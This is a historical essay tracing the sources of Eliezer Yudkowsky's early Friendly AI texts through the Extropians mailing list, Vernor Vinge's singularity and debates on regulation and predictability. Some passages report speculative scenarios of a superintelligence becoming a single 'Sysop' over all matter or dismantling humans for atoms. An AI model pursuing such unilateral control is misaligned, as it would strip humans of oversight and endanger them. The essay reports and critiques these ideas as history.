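# Intellectual sources of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early Friendly AI writing

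## The writer, the texts and how borrowing can be shown

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. The term also covers the theory of how to build one, which he worked out in web essays and design documents between 1996 and 2001. At first he wanted smarter-than-human machines as soon as possible, and by the end he had written a nearly book-length plan for making one benevolent. He drew on science fiction, AI research, evolutionary psychology and discussions among an online circle of futurists, and he acknowledged these sources unevenly. Separating what he borrowed from what he added depends largely on dates.

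Yudkowsky was born in Chicago on 11 September 1979 and attended neither high school nor university. Kevin Roose's profile for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted in 2025, describes a boy from an Orthodox Jewish family who left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, read a lot of science fiction and taught himself computer science. He found company online among the Extropians, a transhumanist movement with a mailing list. Because he had no syllabus or thesis bibliography, historians have to infer what he read from what he wrote. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the nonprofit's declared purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It took its present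 name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

New Statesman (2025) divides Yudkowsky's thinking about AI into three stages: in his youth he delighted in the superhuman minds in the novelist Vernor Vinge's work, then he accepted that AI could turn out malign but thought people could align it with human values, and lately he has become a prophet of AI doom. The early texts begin in the first stage and continue into the second.

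### The texts

The dates below come from Yudkowsky's announcements to the Extropians list, from Timelines, and from the version history at the back of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

- *Staring into the Singularity* (18 November 1996): an essay on how far smarter-than-human beings would exceed human understanding.
- *Coding a Transhuman AI*, or CaTAI (7 September 1998; version 2.0a, 18 May 2000): a design for an AI that improves itself.
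- *The Plan to Singularity* (draft, September 1999; version 1.0, 1 January 2000): a strategy for building such an AI before nanotechnology destroyed humanity.
- *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (18 May 2001): the theory of intelligence from CaTAI, as a separate document.
- *Creating Friendly AI*, or CFAI (version 0.9, 18 April 2001; version 1.0, 15 June 2001): the goal system of a benevolent AI.

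Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced the 1996 essay. His post, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), recommends the essay to all humans on Earth and gives its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. Two years later, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (1998), he offered the list "a fairly massive tome", 210 kilobytes long and about half complete. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". He took the word "Power", meaning a mind vastly beyond the human, from Vinge's fiction. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), he told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" with version 2.0a.

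The documents are harder to date because they grew out of one another. CFAI began as an unfinished section of CaTAI, and Yudkowsky put its size at 187 kilobytes in January 2001 and 909 kilobytes in June. An "open commentary" version circulated among transhumanists from April, so readers had two months to influence the text before version 1.0. A passage in CFAI may be older than the date on the title page, or may owe something to a correspondent whom nobody can now identify.

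### The vocabulary

Yudkowsky wrote for people who already knew most of his terms. He uses "the Singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears; for Vinge it is also the point past which prediction fails. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky describes a "seed" AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In *The Plan to Singularity* he adds that it would start out "dumber than human" and use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again.

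The glossary of CFAI defines a transhuman mind as substantially more able than a human one, and a superintelligence as enormously more able. Yudkowsky separates weak superintelligence, which is human thought at much higher speed, from strong superintelligence, whose gap from humans is like the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He also passes on a suggestion that a transhuman would have three or four times human computing capacity, a superintelligence a hundred or a thousand times, and a Power billions or trillions of times the capacity of everyone on Earth together.

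Uploading means moving a human mind from a brain to a computer. Yudkowsky's glossary calls the classic method a "Moravec Transfer", after the roboticist Hans Moravec. A medical robot small enough to swim through the brain scans a neuron until it can predict the neuron's outputs, then takes the neuron's place. Repeating this for every neuron would transfer the mind without any loss of consciousness. Such a robot would require molecular nanotechnology, K. Eric Drexler's proposal for machines, some of them able to copy themselves, that build objects atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky calls nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

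### What counts as evidence

Vinge, Moravec and Drexler are easy to identify as sources because their names or terms they coined appear in the texts. Most borrowing is harder to see, and the evidence for it is much stronger in some cases than in others.

Yudkowsky's own statement that he got an idea from somebody is the best evidence available, especially if he made it at the time. In the 1998 announcement of CaTAI, he credits Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, with prompting the document. More had challenged the claim that human-level AI implies transhuman AI. Yudkowsky set out to list the principles that would govern such an AI's progress, and realised that the list needed a page of its own. There is no reason to doubt this story, but it explains why CaTAI was written and very little of its contents, so credits of this kind may reveal little about where a text's ideas came from.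 They also depend on Yudkowsky's memory. In a footnote to the numerical scale of minds in CFAI, he admits that he cannot recall who suggested it to him.

If a 2001 document cites a book, its author knew of the book by then, although he may have found it after he had the idea. Sometimes Yudkowsky also states what he took from a source. The CFAI glossary, for example, traces the word "wirehead", for a mind that stimulates its own pleasure centre, to stories by Larry Niven and Spider Robinson. A missing citation proves little. CFAI's reference list contains nothing by Vinge, Moravec or the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, yet all three appear in the glossary, where Yudkowsky tells readers who have not met Turing-computability to drop everything and read Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

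A dated post to a mailing list can show that Yudkowsky had met an idea by a certain day. The evidence is good if he replied to the post, and weaker if he only subscribed to the list at the time, because he may not have read the post. Affiliations are similar evidence. In May 2000 Yudkowsky signed himself as a member of the Extropy Institute and a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired. He therefore had access to Drexler's ideas, but the affiliations don't show which ones he borrowed.

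Shared wording is weaker evidence still, and its value depends on how unusual the words are. Two writers could easily both say "smarter than human" by chance, but if both write "Power" with a capital, they very probably have a common source. Even then, they may never have opened the book the term came from, because a coinage spreads quickly on a busy mailing list. The weakest evidence is resemblance, where two people say similar things and no document connects them. Anyone who thinks for long about machines that design machines is likely to reach some of the same conclusions as others who have done so, so a resemblance is at most a reason to look for better evidence.

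All of this concerns influence, or whether Yudkowsky knew of an earlier idea. Priority, or who said it first, is a separate question and usually easier to answer. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity". Von Neumann used the word this way before Vinge did, but any influence he had on Yudkowsky could have come entirely through Vinge's quotation.

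The same distinction applies to the statistician I. J. Good. On his personal website, Yudkowsky credits Good with coining "intelligence explosion" for the idea that a machine able to improve itself would set off a rapid rise in intelligence. Yudkowsky thus accepts that Good came first. But the page mentions a book due out in late 2006 and uses a name that the institute adopted in 2013, so it does not show that Yudkowsky had read Good by 2001.

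People also rediscover ideas. Yudkowsky saw this happening around him and joked about it in *Singularity debate: King James version* (1998), a mock-biblical account of the list's arguments in which the Singularity reveals itself to a series of thinkers and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". A self-taught writer is more prone to this than most because he has no teacher to tell him that others have already written about an idea.

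Three verdicts are then possible. An idea is inherited if Yudkowsky took it over unchanged, adapted if he took it over and changed it, and apparently new if it has no known predecessor. The first two verdicts require some evidence of influence. If an earlier author had the idea but nothing connects Yudkowsky with that author, the idea is not new, but calling it inherited would be a guess, since he may have rediscovered it. The third verdict is only "apparently new" because it rests on not having found a predecessor, and the surviving record has large gaps.

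### Gaps in the record

The 1996 essay no longer circulates in its original form. The usual copy, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, is dated 27 May 2001 and mentions the Singularity Institute, which was founded more than three years after the first version. In the 2001 copy, Yudkowsky asks what happens to the doubling of computing speeds once AIs do the research. This question would be good evidence of his early thinking about self-improvement if it could be dated to 1996. The announcement from November 1996, however, mentions only incomprehensible minds and hurrying to the Singularity. It establishes the essay's date and main themes, but dating any particular sentence to 1996 requires other evidence.

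*The Plan to Singularity* has a similar but milder problem, because Yudkowsky marked his changes. The surviving copy is version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001, and he warns in notes at several points that the institute's founding has made much of the document obsolete.

CFAI survives as a reissue under the institute's later name, with a tidied reference list. One entry has an access date of November 2012. Another is Nick Bostrom's paper on existential risks, published in 2002, the year after version 1.0. The 2001 text may have cited a draft and an editor updated the entry, or the entry may be new. An item in the list therefore does not by itself prove that Yudkowsky knew the work in June 2001. Discussion of the work in the body of the text is safer evidence.

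The Extropians archive is incomplete at the beginning. In August 1996 Max More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that no archive existed for the list's first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. Someone wrote in a thread that month, *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, that they had almost all the old posts, but publishing them would have meant asking each writer for permission.

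Yudkowsky learned of the gap only in June 1999, when another member told him that the early list had been for paying members, who could not copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived it. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied the same day that he should relax, because More himself had practically everything since 1991 or 1992.

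In the exchange, Yudkowsky explained that he had first thought the archive covered the whole list and had later formed the impression that the list itself began in 1996. Evidently he had not read the missing posts from the early 1990s, so those posts are unlikely to include anything that directly shaped his first essays. The gap in the archive is a bigger problem for working out who had an idea first. An idea that looks new in a 1998 post may have been common on the list in 1993 and have reached him through older members who were still repeating it. A historian of the movement who writes as Deku-shrub has recovered most issues of the magazine *Extropy* from 1988 to 1996, which fill part of the gap.

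The record is rich from July 1996 onwards. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable collection of about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, since enlarged with posts from the successor list. The date stamps are not always reliable. One index of the archive, headed *Extropians*, runs from 25 July 1996 to 7 February 2036, presumably because somebody's computer clock was wrong. When a post's date matters, it is worth checking against the replies.

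Yudkowsky has disowned his early work. On one page of his website, he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". On another, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to have his name. All five texts date from 2001 or earlier, so both statements cover them. The statements concern whether the ideas were right, not where they came from. They do affect how far to trust his later recollections, because he now has settled views about his younger self's mistakes. When such a recollection conflicts with a post from the 1990s, the post is more reliable evidence.

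## The Extropians mailing list as the setting

The Extropians' mailing list opened in 1991 and belonged to Max More's Extropy Institute in California. More, an English philosopher, had changed his surname from O'Connor. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found that other members had taken new names too, and they had their own handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!"

In July 1996 the list moved to a new server, and More reposted the movement's creed for newer subscribers. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five principles, which members remembered by the phrase "BEST DO IT SO", according to Robert Munafo's *Extropianism*. Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, Self-Transformation meant improving oneself through reason and experiment, and Dynamic Optimism meant acting on positive expectations. Intelligent Technology meant using science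 to overcome natural limits, and Spontaneous Order meant voluntary, decentralised cooperation, modelled on the free market.

The last principle contained most of the political content. More hoped that society would evolve beyond democracy to a system of power shared among autonomous individuals. He argued that no group of experts could run an economy, because prices carry more information than any person or organisation could collect. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that private ownership of resources, even of the air, might help the environment. The Singularity appears in one sentence of the Principles, as something "some of us" expected.

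The regulars included Robin Hanson, later an economist, who wanted to set up betting markets in ideas. The Observer placed him first among the movement's thinkers. Other regulars were the cryptographer Hal Finney, the chemist Eugene Leitl, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was at the start of his career. The LessWrong post *a double feature on the extropians* also names Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. It adds that Finney and two other members, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, are the three likely candidates for the inventor of Bitcoin.

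Yudkowsky probably knew many of the movement's ideas before he joined. Readers of his work recall that he has credited both Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), at different times, with making him a transhumanist. Their recollection is second-hand but plausible. According to The New Atlantis, Regis's book portrays the network of futurists around Drexler, the cryonics organisation Alcor and the L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies. Rheingold's review of the book lists nanotechnology and downloading minds into computers among the beliefs in circulation. Max More put the book among the first ten on his reading list, so an idea that Yudkowsky had in common with the mailing list could have reached him through Regis instead.

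The evidence is better for where Yudkowsky first met the word "Singularity." In November 1996 he told the list that it was in Vinge's postscript to the story "Bookworm, Run!" Years later he named page 47 of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which contains that story, so the two statements agree that his source was a book.

### Promoting the Singularity in 1996

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky announced both *Staring into the Singularity* and *Algernon's Law*, an essay on raising intelligence by brain surgery that he had written in a week. In the essay, he argued that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence would be a net evolutionary disadvantage (Yudkowsky, 1996).

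Ten days later Yudkowsky tried to recruit an outsider. *Fortune* had interviewed someone, apparently a pioneer of the web, who spoke highly of nanotechnology, and list members talked of introducing him to the group. None of them contacted him, so Yudkowsky wrote him a letter and posted it to the list. The letter, *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), argued in six lines that human history would end in less than thirty years.

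The argument starts from the observation that computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, each doubling takes eighteen months of their subjective time, which passes twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling after machines match human researchers takes eighteen months, the next nine, and the next four and a half. The series adds up to three years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. To estimate the date, Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and computers of the time at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and three more years give his date of about 2025. He admitted in the same letter that the arguments were "actually totally implausible", too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't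 think.

The letter introduces the Extropians in its first line and closes with "Up and Out", very likely a shortened form of the Extropian greeting. Two days later, when members were drafting a form letter to spread their ideas, Yudkowsky told them not to use the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". He wrote that individualism was not necessary to the idea either, and that the sole goal was for the idea to infect a majority of the human race as soon as possible.

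Damien Sullivan, who posted under a name adapted from a Vinge novel, replied that the strong version of the Singularity might seem more cultish than Extropianism did. He asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond to the package. He also doubted Yudkowsky's claim that a human from a few thousand years ago could not understand modern society, since a child from that time would grow up no different from children now. He pointed out that even Vinge had set stories after the Singularity with more or less ordinary humans in them.

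Yudkowsky answered the point about Vinge the same morning. He said that nobody, including Vinge, can write about beings smarter than themselves. To support this, he pasted in a passage from *Staring into the Singularity* that quotes Vinge and Larry Niven on the difficulty. His reply shows that the essay contained this passage within two weeks of the first announcement.

### Drafts and critics

Members treated even the movement's creed as open to revision. In July 1996 More said he wanted to broaden the appeal of Extropian ideas, and Hanson objected that he would rather find out which ideas the members shared. Another member, Kurt Rongey, thought the trouble came from trying to build a movement on spontaneous order. In August More thanked two critics for their comments and planned to merge Self-Transformation into a broader principle of improvement, but a later version kept it separate.

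Yudkowsky's design documents went through the same process. More's challenge about human-level AI had led to CaTAI in 1998, and in September 2000 Yudkowsky took time off from revising it to write what he called a small subpaper on Friendly AI. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, posted on 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list that the subpaper was now 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the size of the rest of CaTAI. He invited comments but asked readers to check the frequently asked questions first. Yudkowsky says in CFAI that these questions came from mailing lists "over the years", so part of the document answers earlier critics.

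The table of contents changed between April and June. "Causal rewrite semantics", part of the theory of how an AI could correct its creators' mistakes, became "causal validity semantics". A new part on "cleanly Friendly" goal systems opened the design chapter and included material on programmers' statements that had come much later in the April version. The June version also dropped the word "secret" from the "secret actual definition of Friendliness". The policy chapter kept its headings, including one for regulation with a minus sign after it. The two tables don't show whether anyone asked for the changes.

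Yudkowsky also started his own mailing list. The LessWrong memoir *my recollection of how this all got started* traces it to his posts about "shock levels", a scale of how extreme a technology people can think about coherently. The list was for discussing Shock Level 4, the top of the scale.

### The Singularitarian Principles

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined "Singularitarian", an existing word for people who believed that a singularity was coming. Under the new definition, a Singularitarian had to think greater-than-human intelligence desirable and work to create it. The surviving text dates from 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky revised it on 19 April 2001, the day after he circulated the Friendly AI draft, so its remarks on Friendly AI may have been added then.

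Yudkowsky breaks with Extropian individualism mainly through the principle of Globalism. He writes that someone who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind wants a Singularity but is not a Singularitarian. "You can be in it for the godhood", provided you believe that godhood is available to everyone else. He compares this with libertarianism, which means advocating liberty for a whole society, whatever one's motives. He is careful not to condemn selfishness, and explains to newcomers that several transhumanist philosophies have selfish foundations, which he sees as part of an overreaction to Communism.

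Yudkowsky kept the Extropians' hostility to authority. In his principle of Independence, he credits it to transhumanism and Extropianism, and says that neither he, Vinge nor the Singularity Institute has authority over other Singularitarians. In his example, if Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan and Bob hires Carol to write an AI, Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience. All three are pursuing the same personal goal and using one another to reach it. That goal, however, has changed from the Extropian one of improving oneself to bringing about one event for the whole human race.

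CFAI moves further from More's ideal of distributed power. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly superintelligence would likely become a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He argued that if there were many independent superintelligences, sooner or later one would attack the others, or torture its own inhabitants behind defences that nobody could break. A Sysop could leave people free to do as they liked until they tried to harm someone. Yudkowsky thought humans abuse power because evolution shaped them to, and he expected no such tendency in minds in general. He left the decision about becoming a Sysop to the AI, which might find that no single entity can be trusted with power.

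### The argument against regulating AI

CFAI's case against regulation looks like plain Extropian politics, so it is a good test of whether Yudkowsky inherited his ideas from the Extropians. The case starts from his view that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He expected a committee, or Congress, to enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible. In his experience people favoured "unbreakable" rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought would fail. They would probably mistake features he considered essential, such as an AI's ability to revise its own goals and code, for loopholes.

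A review board could do some good without understanding the subject better than the best researchers, if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and Yudkowsky expected the damage to outweigh the benefit. He also opposed making any theory official, including his own, because politics would then replace the free exchange of ideas.

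Yudkowsky's most technical objection concerns verification. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can check for encryption fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether programmers have avoided rationalising when they explain moral ideas to an AI. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into independent parts. Programmers who didn't grasp the concept would write code that only looked modular. He concluded that no law could be both verifiable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI.

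Yudkowsky also argued that if governments outlawed AI research, the leading project would be more likely to belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about Friendliness. He applied the same reasoning to Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies. He preferred informal pressure on AI projects and support for the ones he considered safest.

Max More would have agreed with nearly all of this, but for different reasons. He distrusted experts because knowledge is scattered among millions of people and only prices can bring it together. CFAI's argument relies on knowledge being concentrated in a few brilliant teams, and it doesn't involve prices. More and CFAI both object to giving some people power over others because of a clever idea.

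In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky himself traces Singularitarianism to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", and before that to libertarian science fiction. He remarks that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gives separate reasons for not suppressing technology. One is that transhumanists who tried to ban each other's favourite technologies would all lose. Another is that a law on nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws on AI. He also supports limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which a strict anarchocapitalist would find hard to justify.

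Yudkowsky's distrust of regulation predated his time on the list, if his later account is right. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he attributes it to his father and to Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. The *Principles* contains the same example, which gives this memory some earlier support. Pournelle's book is also on More's reading list. The Extropians may have done little more than confirm what Yudkowsky already believed.

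The verification argument doesn't depend on the politics, and someone who favours strong government could accept it. But it proves less than Yudkowsky wanted, because a law that can't guarantee a Friendly AI could still be worth having if it made a disaster less likely. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) faulted CFAI for neglecting politics. In the exchange that followed, Yudkowsky asked for one enforceable regulation that would "improve the chances" of a safe Singularity, which is a fairer test than a guarantee. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the danger of unregulated AI, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate it.

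The claim about the brightest researchers is weaker, for a reason CFAI gives. As computers get faster, building an AI takes less genius, but making it Friendly stays just as hard. Eventually a team could be clever enough to build an AI but not to make it Friendly. With enough computing power, Yudkowsky wrote, humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects "but not a hundred". The talent of the leading team would then offer little protection, and the case against regulation depends mostly on his expectation that governments would make things worse. He had some reasons for expecting this, mainly the public's habit of imagining AIs as resentful humans, but most of his confidence came from the politics he grew up with. He inherited this distrust of government, partly from sources older than the list, and adapted it into the argument in CFAI.

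## Vinge's singularity as a limit on prediction

Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity from Vernor Vinge, who came to it through a story he could not write. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and sold his first science fiction in 1964. One of his earliest stories, "Bookworm, Run!", is about a chimpanzee in a brain-acceleration experiment. He wrote it in his teens, according to Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*. The natural sequel would have been about the first human being to get such treatment. Vinge once tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

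Vinge told this anecdote in a note to "Bookworm, Run!". The article *Vinge law* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped build, reproduces much of the note. Vinge advised writers to keep their superhumans offstage, or to show them when they are children, in disguise or senile. A bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, Vinge wrote, but no dog could, and a human author who imagines a greater mind is roughly in the dog's position.

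Vinge remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes his reasoning from an interview with Locus. Once a machine matched human intelligence, people would no longer supply the new ideas, so the future would be "in some sense unknowable". In January 1983 he published a short piece in Omni, which *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war before then to keep the world intelligible. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem. The SF Encyclopedia explains that its characters are in suspended animation while the Singularity apparently takes place.

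Vinge's note to "Bookworm, Run!", published in the 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, reuses part of a sentence from his 1983 Omni piece, with small changes. In 1983 he stated that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, while in 1987 he described what happens to authors when they consider the possibility. He also dropped the comparison to a black hole and called the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This is milder, because applying a new model implies some hope of understanding.

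By 1993, when he spoke at a NASA symposium, Vinge was predicting that technology would produce minds greater than human and claiming that human models of the world would fail once those minds existed. *Technological Singularity* lists four ways such minds could arise: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge says he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

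The forecast and the limit on prediction could each be true without the other. Von Neumann's "essential singularity", as Vinge read it, involved a future beyond prediction, but with ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman minds. Greater minds might also arrive and turn out to be fairly predictable. To get from the forecast to the limit, Vinge needs the further premise that nobody can anticipate a mind much better than their own. His main evidence for it is the experience of science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is thin support, because a novelist has to supply dialogue, plots and inner lives, while somebody planning for the arrival of such minds may only need to know whether those minds will leave people alive.

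Vinge never kept to the strict version himself. In January 1995 he told Kevin Kelly, in *Singular Visionary*, that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet his 1993 essay is full of speculation about what lies there, including human extinction and the use of human-like minds as components of larger ones. The essay also distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is better in kind. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of thinking by a speeded-up dog would produce any human insight. CFAI draws the same distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, using a chimpanzee instead of a dog. Yudkowsky very probably took the distinction from Vinge's essay or from list members who had read it.

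### Page 47

*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, which Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians list on 7 September 1998, the day he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, describes how he discovered the idea. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken* and wanted to upload himself, walk through the worlds of his favourite books and build his own planet. Then he borrowed *True Names* from the library and, in the second paragraph of page 47, read the sentence about extrapolation breaking down. His first thought was "Yes, he's right," and his next was that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published *Staring into the Singularity* a few months after reading the page, so he was sixteen or just seventeen when he read it.

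This agrees with his statement of November 1996 that he had met the idea in Vinge's note to "Bookworm, Run!". Yudkowsky was using "True Names" as shorthand for the collection *True Names ...and Other Dangers*, though it is also the title of a novella listed second in Worlds Without End's contents list for the book. The passage that Arbital quotes from page 47 is the note to "Bookworm, Run!", the first story in the collection. People tend to improve conversion stories like the 1998 post as they retell them, but Yudkowsky made the 1996 statement within months of the event, and few of his borrowings have better evidence.

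*Staring into the Singularity* took the word "singularity" from Vinge, along with his view that the arrival of greater minds is the event that matters and his rule that nobody can write properly about beings smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky's first addition was enthusiasm. He wanted humanity to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, whereas Vinge was sorry to lose the interstellar empires he had wanted.

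Vinge used "singularity" to mean a failure of models, but Yudkowsky's essay also associated it with infinity, through computing speeds that double at ever shorter intervals. By 1998 the essay also contained a function, T(n), for naming numbers so large that he joked about winning a highest-number contest with it. In a letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal in March 2000, Yudkowsky admitted that he was among those who had "half-seriously" speculated about growth going to infinity. He explained that people had since confused graphs of such growth with Vinge's idea, and quoted page 47 to show what the word really meant. The letter traces the term to an analogy with black holes, but page 47 doesn't mention that analogy. He may have read the Omni piece by then, or picked up the analogy from other people.

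His third addition was a belief about what would follow the Singularity. In the 1998 post he recalled having been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and that he would survive and become one. He couldn't have got this from page 47, because if the world after the Singularity is beyond human understanding, nobody can know that its most powerful inhabitants will be ethical. Vinge's fiction doesn't support the belief either. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a Power wakes after five billion years and destroys or absorbs millions of civilisations, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. By 1998 Yudkowsky thought his essay had got "large chunks" of the Singularity wrong.

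### Planning for the unpredictable

If Vinge's limit is absolute, nobody can predict anything about the world after greater minds arrive. Planning for that world is then pointless, because nobody can say that one way of building those minds will lead to a better world than another. A programmer who gives the first such machine a goal has no reason to expect the goal to last, or to have the intended effect if it does.

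In the abstract of his symposium paper, which survives in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge asks whether people can guide events they can't prevent. He answers that humans are "the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions. But he compares this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

In 1998 Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea from writers and members of the list, and Nick Bostrom's addressed this problem directly. Bostrom distinguished three meanings of "the singularity": very rapid change, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. Calling the future unpredictable is a stronger claim than saying we know little about it, because it means that nobody can know what will happen. Anyone convinced of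 this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well.

Bostrom wasn't convinced that the singularity limited prediction in the way Vinge claimed. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. Most importantly, he thought that the people who built a superintelligence could influence its values and that, unless they made a serious mistake, the superintelligence would keep those values. He could imagine one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, though he couldn't see why anybody would build it. Someone who knew its purpose could predict that it would make park benches without following any of its reasoning.

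In September 1998, Yudkowsky responded by doing without predictions. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their taking humans apart for spare atoms, perhaps for efficiency. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by the probability of this varying between 0% and 90%. He reasoned that all earlier generations had died, humanity would die eventually, and some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in waiting.

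If one course of action is best whatever happens, a person can follow it without knowing what will happen. But Yudkowsky's argument only compares going ahead with delaying the same choice, and omits the option of going ahead in a different way. Once a designer can make the spare-atoms outcome less likely, its probability matters a great deal, because the design is meant to reduce it. The argument also treats the death of everyone alive as acceptable if something greater replaces them, which few people outside the list would have accepted.

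### How much could humans understand?

The Extropians discussed Vinge's Singularity on their mailing list from 6 to 19 September 1998. Hal Finney reposted a message from July about a popular analogy, in which posthumans are as far above people as people are above insects. The analogy is usually taken to show that people have no more hope of understanding posthumans than insects have of understanding human society. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything in our sense, so the comparison needs restating. Insects instead have a rough model of the world, which evolution built into their instincts. A butterfly's model covers flowers, predators, hunger and rest, and it works fairly well on people, since the butterfly treats them as large animals and flies away. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches live among humans very successfully. Finney concluded that humans might predict simple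 things about posthumans, at a level we can grasp, while missing nearly all of their thought. He suggested that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be such predictions.

The butterfly analogy is weaker than it seems. Butterflies are good at avoiding large animals because, over millions of years, natural selection eliminated those that weren't. Humans would have no such history with their first superintelligence. The butterfly's model also fails when it matters most, for example when a farmer ploughs up the meadow. But Finney was right to distinguish predicting a few simple facts about a mind from following its reasoning, a distinction missing from Vinge's claim.

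Vinge joined the discussion on 16 September and reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The second point is much weaker than "completely unknowable". He said that his idea did not specify or restrict the posthuman world at all, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He also ranked some possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff first, meaning an extremely fast rise to superhuman intelligence, in this case through finely distributed computer systems. He put second a future in which no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage complex software.

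Hanson had organised the discussion around Vinge to get one precise claim to examine, but he now gave up, with the words "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and did not want to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Hanson had reason to be frustrated, since "less understandable" rules out very little. But the weaker claim is easier to believe and leaves some room for planning.

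### Complexity and simplicity

Yudkowsky defended the stronger version. His comment for Hanson was limited to 1,500 words, and he expanded it in *Singularity Analysis: A Series of Educated Guesses* (1998). He argues there that two barriers, which he calls the complexity barrier and the simplicity barrier, keep humans from understanding the Singularity.

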